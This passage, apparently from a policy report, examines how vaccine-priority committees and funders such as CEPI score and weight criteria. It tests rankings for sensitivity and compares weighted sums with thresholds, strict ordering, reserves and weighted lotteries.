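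| Vaccine | Equal weights | Core members' weights | Programme and policy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus-diphtheria | 83.8 | 90.2 | 82.7 |
| Measles, second dose | 63.8 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Yellow fever | 63.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| Meningococcal A | 63.1 | 57.8 | 61.0 |

Tetanus-diphtheria ranks first by a wide margin in every column. The core members' weights break the tie between yellow fever and meningococcal A, but raising the weight on programme and policy to 30% reverses the order of the lower three vaccines. Tetanus-diphtheria would lose first place to meningococcal A only if that weight rose above about 62%.

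In all three countries, the top-ranked vaccine stayed first under the other weights tried here, and only lower ranks changed. Three cases are too few to suggest a general rule, and each winner was strong on most criteria. Lower ranks also matter more in these decisions than in ACIP's choice of who went next, because a ministry introduces several vaccines over five years and one that drops from fourth to sixth can be left out of the plan.

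CEPI had 18 proposals for vaccines against Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah virus, and assumed it could fund no more than 14. Which four would miss out therefore mattered much more than which one ranked first.

### What each test can miss

The simplest test of a ranking is to change one weight at a time, as in the calculation for deaths in Iran. This doesn't show what happens when several weights change at once. Suppose option A leads by 6 points, and moving either of two weights to the edge of its reasonable range cuts that lead by 4 points. A stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind if both are made.

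Botwright and colleagues describe a version of this test in WHO's CAPACITI tool, where members can change weights and scores during the meeting and see how the totals change. This is useful when a score rests on poor data, because the committee can see whether better data might change its recommendation. Botwright and colleagues also found in early trials that longer scoring scales gave committees a false sense of precision, so the 2019 version limited scores to a range of 0 to 10.

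Equal weights are a common comparison, and the toolkit includes them. But an option that ranks first under both the committee's weights and equal weights can still rank lower under one member's weights if those are more uneven than the committee's.

In Iran, 12 of the 17 criteria were about importance, so equal weights gave that domain 71% of the total instead of 67%. Testing equal weights therefore barely changed the balance between importance and feasibility. This may partly explain why Fotouhi and colleagues found that the three classes of weight had little effect on the final order. They suggest dropping the classes and requiring a minimum number of criteria from each domain. That would be simpler, but the number of criteria in each domain would then set the balance between them.

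Drawing weights at random tests a ranking against many combinations at once. If every combination of Uganda's four weights is equally likely, tetanus-diphtheria ranks first in at least 84% of them. This figure includes weights that no committee member would defend, and is calculated as if the scores were certain.

CEPI's analysis went further by allowing for uncertain scores. Gouglas and Marsh (2019) report in *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* that 44 outside experts reviewed the 18 proposals, with three to five experts on each. The experts gave worst-case, best-case and most likely values for five probabilities, such as the chance that a vaccine was technically feasible and the chance that manufacturers could make it fast enough in an outbreak.

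The model multiplied these probabilities where every step had to succeed. For example, chances of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give an overall 0.17 chance of a useful vaccine. The advisers' weights then applied to only two results, the chance of a vaccine for the target disease and the chance that the same technology would work against new diseases. A simulation estimated how likely each proposal was to take each rank. Gouglas and Marsh also removed the estimates of reviewers who differed most from their colleagues, which did not substantially change the proposals' performance.

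They conclude that the model broadly matched the advisers' recommendations, even though experts and advisers disagreed widely among themselves. This match is weak evidence, because any two lists of 14 chosen from the same 18 proposals must share at least ten. The differences between the model's list and the advisers' list are more informative. The advisers wanted a variety of technologies for each disease, and the model had no criterion for this. Adding one would have been hard, because variety is a property of the whole set of funded proposals and cannot be scored for a single proposal.

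Dropping or merging a criterion can reveal double counting. Iran's committee merged or removed four overlapping criteria before it ranked the vaccines, though Fotouhi and colleagues don't report how the vaccines would have ranked with them. The committee kept separate criteria for deaths and for disability-adjusted life years, which already include years lost to early death. Ethiopia's committee counted both the new cases of a disease each year and the share of people who had it. Removing the second criterion leaves the hexavalent vaccine first. Dropping or merging criteria can't reveal that one is missing from the list, as one was from CEPI's.

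| Exercise | Tests reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | None with other weights | Hexavalent first |
| Iran | Unweighted ranks, no formal sensitivity analysis | HPV first, with little effect from the classes of weight |
| Uganda | Equal weights, core members' average, each member's own weights | Tetanus-diphtheria first under equal and average weights |
| Tunisia | Comparison of doctors by subgroup | Obesity weighted above age on average |
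| CEPI | Simulation, removal of outlying reviewers' estimates | 14 preferred proposals |

Of the three national rankings, only Uganda's examined the weights of individual members. The core members' weights were consistent and all led to the same order, while the weights of the non-core members, who had no vote, differed noticeably. The voters' agreement may therefore not extend to the organisations that would have to pay for or deliver the vaccines.

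### When the weights or scores are wrong

A ranking can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Ethiopia's hexavalent vaccine ranked first on incidence and prevalence and second on mortality. But Ethiopian children already receive vaccines against all six diseases, in two separate products. Switching would mainly reduce the number of injections and the demand for cold storage, and it would prevent further disease mostly by raising coverage. If the committee had ranked the vaccine last on those three criteria because it would prevent few additional cases, the published ranks and weights would put measles-rubella first. Testing different weights would not have revealed this problem, because it lies in what the scores measured.

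Uganda's scores came from GRADE, which rates the quality of evidence. A vaccine could therefore score well on the severity of its disease because the studies were good, even if the disease was fairly mild. The large lead of tetanus-diphtheria may partly reflect better research.

In the Tunisian study, the weights are the numbers in doubt. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis to Prioritize People for COVID-19 Vaccination* reports the average weights from 60 doctors, who each answered an average of 31 questions in about ten minutes.

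| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Obesity (body mass index over 40) | 16.2% |
| Age (over 75) | 12.7% |
| Chronic lung disease | 10.8% |
| Chronic heart disease | 10.3% |
| Bone marrow or organ transplant | 10.1% |
| Weakened immune system | 9.6% |
| Diabetes | 9.0% |
| Kidney failure | 8.4% |
| Active cancer | 6.9% |
| High blood pressure | 6.0% |

Under this points system, a 40-year-old with severe obesity scores 16.2 and a 40-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure scores 15, so both rank above a healthy 80-year-old, who scores 12.7. Because the aim was to reduce severe illness and death, researchers can check the weights against data. In the American figures that ACIP saw in 2020, people aged 80 and over died of COVID-19 at about 43 times the rate of people aged 35 to 54. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis to Prioritize People for COVID-19 Vaccination* itself cites a CDC estimate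 that obesity multiplies the risk of death by 1.3. Age seems to have too little weight, as in Utah's formula, even allowing for the illnesses that are scored separately.

The researchers were surprised that obesity ranked above age, but noted that Italian doctors had done the same when ranking patients for hospital beds. They tested the weights by comparing subgroups of doctors. This can show whether specialists disagree, but it can't detect an error they all share, such as underestimating the effect of age. Unlike ACIP's plus signs, though, these ratings come with weights, so anyone can add up the points for two imaginary patients and object to the result.

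### Did governments follow the rankings?

There is little evidence on whether committees' scores influence ministries. Iran's health ministry endorsed its committee's plan in principle. In Ethiopia, Memirie and colleagues say only that they expect the ministry to endorse and carry out the recommendations. The strongest reported result is from Uganda, where the recommendations "were accepted in full", according to the Sabin Vaccine Institute's paper in *BMJ Global Health* on the precursor to PriorityVax. The institute supports the software, so it has an interest in the outcome. Uganda's committee also ran the software alongside its usual review, so it is impossible to tell whether the scores influenced the ministry.

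The Gates Foundation and partners note that countries have sometimes had to delay introducing a vaccine even after their committee recommended it. They advise committees not to change a recommendation if a minister rejects it for lack of money, because the recommendation was based on evidence. This advice protects the committee's independence, but feasibility includes funding, so a shortage of money may be a good reason to score the vaccines again.

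The best measure of the rankings' influence would be the order in which countries introduce the vaccines. Ethiopia plans to introduce its first two in 2026 and 2027. Iran already uses the hexavalent vaccine, but the committee had approved it before the exercise began and removed it from the ranking once the rollout started. Its introduction therefore doesn't show that the ministry followed the scores.

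## Should a committee add up scores at all?

The committees in Ethiopia, Iran and Uganda combined their ratings into one score for each vaccine. Health economists disagree about whether a committee should do this. They mostly discuss agencies that decide which treatments a public health service will fund, but the arithmetic is the same.

### The case for a total

A committee that ranks one option above another has traded one aim against another, even if nobody wrote down the rate. Suppose a district must choose which of two groups to vaccinate. Vaccination would avert three more deaths per 10,000 doses in the first group, but uptake would be 20 percentage points higher in the second. If the district chooses the first, it treats one death averted per 10,000 doses as worth at least 6.7 points of uptake. The next year it chooses a group with 10 points more uptake over one with four more deaths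 averted per 10,000 doses, so it now treats a death averted as worth at most 2.5 points. No single rate fits both decisions. The district may have a good explanation, but if it never stated its weights, probably nobody will notice the discrepancy.

In 2016, a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics, published two reports on multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). In the first, Thokala and colleagues argue that structured, explicit methods can improve decisions. In the second, Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues want decision makers to explore the totals and question any surprises, because the result should be "their decision, not the tool's decision". Baltussen and colleagues add that published weights may raise trust in countries where public bodies rarely explain their decisions. They also think scoring can help an agency with a long backlog and very little capacity,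 such as Colombia's, which had to assess hundreds of treatments and other technologies in 2012 and 2013.

The argument from hidden weights is limited because a series of choices may not fit any single rate of exchange, even though each choice fits some rate. This can happen even when members choose carefully. For example, a member who would never fund a useless treatment, however ill the patients, does not trade effectiveness against severity at a fixed rate. Committees can't avoid trade-offs, but a weighted sum may not correctly describe the ones they want to make.

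### Can good scores make up for a useless treatment?

In *Treacle and smallpox*, Morton (2016) proposes two tests for any scoring formula. A formula fails the treacle test if a completely ineffective treatment can score higher than one that helps patients. The test is named after Venice treacle, a popular 17th-century plague remedy that did nothing. A formula fails the smallpox test if a treatment for a disease that nobody has can score higher than one for a disease that people have.

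Morton tried this on a published model from an English health authority, which scored four options on seven criteria. Option Y came first with 7.87, ahead of W (6.21), X (5.45) and Z (3.05). When Morton set Y's score for need to zero, as if nobody had the disease, its total fell only to 6.09. With effectiveness at zero as well, Y still scored 5.04 and beat Z.

Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018), in *The use of MCDA in HTA*, found the same fault in an application of EVIDEM, a well-known scoring framework for new treatments. Effectiveness had a weight of 0.086, so a placebo could in principle score 0.914 out of 1, though they concede that it might also do badly on some of the other criteria. Marsh was also lead author on ISPOR's second report, so this criticism comes from someone who wants the method to work.

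Both papers trace the problem to a failure of preferential independence, since the value of treating a severe disease depends on whether the treatment works. Morton thinks a good swing-weighting session should expose this. A thoughtful member who is asked how much severity matters would reply that it depends on how effective the treatment is and how many people it can help. If the analyst presses for a number anyway, the resulting weight doesn't mean much.

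One remedy is to multiply. ISPOR's second report describes a formula that a community health service in South Australia used:

value = health gain × (1 + w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ...)

where each d is a score on some other criterion and each w is its weight. Suppose treacle scores 0 on health gain and 1 on severity, while a modest drug scores 0.4 and 0.2. With equal weights, a sum gives treacle 0.5 and the drug 0.3. With a weight of 0.5 on severity, the multiplying formula gives treacle 0 and the drug 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44.

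If a committee multiplies by the number of people who have a disease, polio vaccine will score zero in countries that have no polio because they vaccinate against it. The committee should instead use the number of cases it would expect without the vaccine. Multiplying also rules out only treatments that score exactly zero on a criterion. A treatment with a very small health gain can still outrank one with a larger gain if its other scores are high enough, so anyone who wants a strict minimum for a criterion will want a threshold instead.

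### Costs to other patients

When a health service with a fixed budget funds a new programme, other patients lose the benefit that the money would have bought them. Economists call this lost benefit the *opportunity cost*. Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018), in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, object that MCDA doesn't deal with it adequately. They defend cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA), which compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it produces.

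Many scoring exercises treat cost as one more criterion, as Baltussen and colleagues found in 29 of the 36 studies they reviewed. This can put a programme first even when the same money would produce more benefit elsewhere. In an invented example, a district has £8 million. Programme A scores 80 for benefit and costs the whole £8 million, while four other programmes score 40 each and cost £2 million each. The district gives benefit a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2, and scores cost from 0 for £8 million to 100 for £2 million. A totals 64 and each of the others totals 52, so A comes first and takes all the money. The other four together would have produced 160 points of benefit for the same price. If the district divides cost by benefit instead, A costs £100,000 per point and the others cost £50,000.

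Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues largely accept the objection. They advise committees to leave costs out of the total and use the points only as a fuller measure of benefit, to compare with what other patients would lose. Zero must then mean no benefit at all, and 80 points must be worth twice as much as 40. A scale that gives 0 to the worst option on the list doesn't meet these requirements. ISPOR's second report replies that cost-effectiveness analysts also find it hard to measure what other patients lose, so dropping MCDA would not solve the problem.

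The objection is weaker when a committee is dividing a fixed number of doses, because everyone can see that giving a dose to one group means withholding it from another. It still matters if the groups differ in size. Vaccinating 87 million essential workers takes far more doses than vaccinating 53 million older adults, so ratings for whole groups may not reflect how much good each dose does.

### False precision and convenient criteria

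Campillo-Artero and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent precision of scores is spurious and that summaries can lose important information, but they call this a conjecture and want it tested. *A critical analysis of multi-criteria models for the prioritisation of health threats* comes closest to a test. In its simulations, based on two published studies, poor modelling choices caused variability severe enough to change the ranking. This is a good reason to distrust a badly constructed total score, but it doesn't show that the same experts would have produced a more reliable ranking by discussion.

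A committee can also get the result it wants by choosing criteria that favor it. O'Mahony argues in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis from the Cost-Effectiveness Perspective* that several proposed criteria can be disputed as spurious. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* warns that both the criteria and their weights may depend on who is voting. Deliberate manipulation is hard to prove, but Baltussen and colleagues found double counting in 25 of 35 studies that used scores.

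Discussion without scores leaves just as much room for this. Jit (2018), in *MCDA from a health economics perspective*, points out that scores change with the wording and order of the questions, while the result of a discussion depends on who is in the room and how assertive they are. Jit recommends using both. Members of the public and other interested groups would first agree on the principles, and analysts would then turn these into numbers that the same groups could challenge.

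DiStefano and Krubiner (2020), in *Beyond the numbers*, go further and "strongly caution against" formal scoring. They argue that it hides complex trade-offs and excludes anyone who doesn't know the technical methods. The second objection is fair for weights from a discrete choice experiment, which few members of the public could check, but less convincing for a table of plus signs, which anyone can add up. DiStefano and Krubiner prefer discussion, with aids that help a committee keep track of what other patients would lose.

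Baltussen and colleagues also want every committee to deliberate, whether or not it calculates a total. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the total helps that discussion or replaces it.

### Discussing a table without a total

Health agencies in Britain and the Netherlands have sided with the critics. At a 2012 workshop held by NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, most participants opposed weighting the agency's additional criteria. Experts at a Dutch meeting in 2015 likewise insisted on deliberation.

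The best-known format for this is the evidence-to-decision framework associated with GRADE, the evidence-rating system that Uganda's scores came from. ACIP's evidence-to-recommendations table is closely related. The review *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* lists such frameworks as either an alternative or a complement to MCDA.

In the influenza example, a panel might write "large benefit, hard to deliver" beside older adults and "small benefit, easy to deliver" beside schoolchildren. It might then choose older adults because it judges that averting 12 more deaths per 10,000 doses justifies a slower campaign. A critic can dispute that reason but can't tell whether the panel would have made the same choice if it averted only six more deaths, because the panel never had to say at what number its choice would change.

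A committee can also change its weights without stating by how much. According to CDC's minutes of ACIP's meeting on 23 November 2020, members agreed that cost-effectiveness might not be a primary driver of decisions during a pandemic, but that they might need to analyse it once more vaccines were available. This is a sensible change of priorities, and in a formal model it would have appeared as a lower weight on cost.

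ISPOR's second report says a table without scores is enough when one option is better on every criterion or the trade-offs are clear-cut. Such a table helps least in harder cases, where committee members disagree about the trade-off.

### Strict order

Instead of adding up scores, a committee can put its criteria in strict order and use the second only to break ties on the first. If deaths averted come first and feasibility second, older adults rank above schoolchildren, with 16 deaths averted compared with 4, and feasibility doesn't affect the decision.

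If a committee ranks groups by deaths averted and uses reach only to break ties, it is hard to decide what counts as a tie. Suppose group A averts 16.2 deaths per 10,000 doses and nurses can reach half of it, while group B averts 15.8 and nurses can reach 90%. A ranks first because of a difference of 0.4 deaths, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero. If the committee rounds to whole deaths, both groups score 16 and B ranks first. The rounding rule can therefore change the ranking, as a weight can. ACIP's work group similarly treated a difference of up to 6.5% in deaths as a tie on science, so ethics and implementation determined the order.

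A committee might try to avoid rounding by calling any difference of less than one death a tie. That can leave it with no ranking at all:

| Group | Deaths averted per 10,000 doses | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.2 | 50% |
| B | 15.4 | 70% |
| C | 14.6 | 90% |

A and B tie on deaths, so reach decides between them, and B beats A. B and C also tie on deaths, and C beats B on reach. But A averts 1.6 more deaths than C, too many to count as a tie, so A beats C, and every group loses to one of the others.

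Strict order is sometimes equivalent to adding up weighted scores. If both criteria have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 11 and 1 give exactly the same ranking as strict order, because even ten points on the second criterion can't make up for one point on the first. A committee that finds weights of 11 to 1 absurd should have the same doubts about strict order.

### Minimum thresholds

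A threshold removes any option that scores below a set minimum on any criterion. In the earlier example, with A at (90, 20), B at (50, 50) and C at (20, 90), no weights put B first, but if the committee requires at least 30 on each criterion, only B remains. A minimum of 20 keeps all three, and a weighted sum again ranks B below A or C, while a minimum of 55 removes all three. The committee has to justify the minimum it chooses, just as it would have to justify a weight.

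According to Baltussen and colleagues in 2019, the Dutch National Health Care Institute combined thresholds with severity. It measured severity on a scale from 0 to 1 and benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

| Severity of the condition | Maximum cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | €20,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | €50,000 |
| Above 0.7 | €80,000 |

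The institute then discussed other criteria. Its experts had resisted a fully numerical method, but these limits act as weights. Paying up to €80,000 for a QALY in one group of patients and €20,000 in another makes a QALY in the first group count four times as much. Morton makes the same point about England, where a limit of £50,000 instead of £30,000 for life-extending treatment at the end of life multiplies the weight of those patients' QALYs by 5/3.

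These implied weights are easy to work out, which is an advantage over unscored discussion. But they change in jumps. A treatment that costs €60,000 per QALY passes the first test if the condition's severity is 0.71 and fails if it is 0.69, although few people would see any moral difference between the two.

### Reserves

A reserve system divides the supply into parts and ranks people differently for each part. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed it for medical rationing in 2020, because a single priority list can give everything to the group ranked first. If essential personnel had priority for ventilators in an influenza pandemic, they might get all of them. New York and Minnesota abandoned that priority, and Michigan adopted it. With a reserve, a state could set aside three out of ten ventilators for essential personnel and allocate the other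 seven by medical need.

People learn little from the size of a reserve unless they also know when the authorities fill it. Suppose a district has 100 doses and a queue ordered by medical risk, and 3 in every 10 people throughout the queue live in deprived areas. Without a reserve, people in those areas get 30 doses.

Now the district reserves 40 doses for deprived areas. If it gives out the 60 open doses first, 18 go to people from deprived areas, and the 40 reserved doses go to the next people in line from those areas, for a total of 58. If it gives out the reserved doses first, they go to the 40 people from deprived areas who are nearest the front, including the 18 who would otherwise have received open doses. All 60 open doses then go to people from other areas, so deprived areas get only 40.

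| Doses reserved | Total for deprived areas, reserve first | Total for deprived areas, reserve last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 44 |
| 40 | 40 | 58 |

A reserve of 20 has no effect if the district fills it first, because it then covers only people who would have been vaccinated anyway. A politician could still announce it as help for poor areas, even though it would not change who gets a dose.

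In their simulation of COVID-19 vaccine allocation, Pathak and colleagues filled the reserve last. With 75 million doses, a 20% reserve raised Black and Indigenous people's share of doses from about 18% to 20%, and a 40% reserve raised it to 22%. In their summary, they describe the 22% as close to these groups' 24.6% share of deaths, but in the main text they describe it as well below that share. The simulation assumes that people accept the doses offered. If many refuse, the authorities need another rule for who gets the leftover doses.

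Massachusetts hospitals that used reserves for COVID-19 antibodies faced the same choices about size and order. States that considered setting aside vaccine for vulnerable areas faced them too, and also had to pick an index to identify those areas. An index such as the Area Deprivation Index is itself a weighted sum, so a reserve based on one still depends on weights, which reserves were supposed to replace.

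### Weighted lotteries

A lottery gives everyone who qualifies a chance, and a weighted lottery gives some of them a higher chance than others. Suppose 100 patients need a drug, 30 of them live in deprived areas, and the hospital has 40 courses. In an equal lottery, each patient has a 40% chance and about 12 courses go to deprived areas. If the hospital gives patients from deprived areas a weight of 1.5, making their chances one and a half times as high as everyone else's, they have a 52% chance, the others have a 35% chance, and deprived areas get about 16 courses.

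The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center introduced a lottery of this kind for remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, and Pennsylvania adopted the same system. Patients from neighbourhoods with a deprivation score of 8 or more out of 10 had a better chance of receiving the drug. Pathak and colleagues treat such lotteries as a special case of reserves. They describe the rules but don't report how many extra patients from deprived areas received the drug, so the example shows only that a hospital can run such a lottery.

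A lottery avoids the sharp cut-offs of points systems like Utah's, where half a point could decide whether a patient got antibodies. But a patient who would gain a great deal can lose to one who would gain little. This matters less if the patients' expected benefits are similar or if doctors can't estimate them well. If doctors can tell which patients would benefit more, a lottery gives up some health to give everyone a chance, and the hospital should say how much.

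### Which rule is easiest to challenge?

Critics can challenge a rule more effectively if they can change a number and see who would gain. They can do this with a weighted sum if the committee publishes its scores, as Uganda's did. They can also do it with thresholds, reserves and lotteries if the committee publishes the whole rule, including the order in which it fills places and the index that decides who qualifies. They can't do it with an unscored table. But if the committee explains its decision in words, critics can respond to its reasons, which a bare list of weights leaves out.

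Reserves probably work better than weights in a public debate. Someone who has no idea whether equity deserves a weight of 0.3 can still have an opinion about setting aside 40 of every 100 doses for poor areas. But someone who heard only the 40% figure would have expected the reserve to do far more for Black and Indigenous people than it did in Pathak and colleagues' simulation. The reserve applied only after the first 25 million people in the top priority tier had been served, so with 75 million doses it was about 27% of the supply. It also reached those groups so indirectly that, at supplies below 100 million doses, reserving just 5% of doses for them by race would have had a similar effect, though American courts might well have rejected a reserve based on race.
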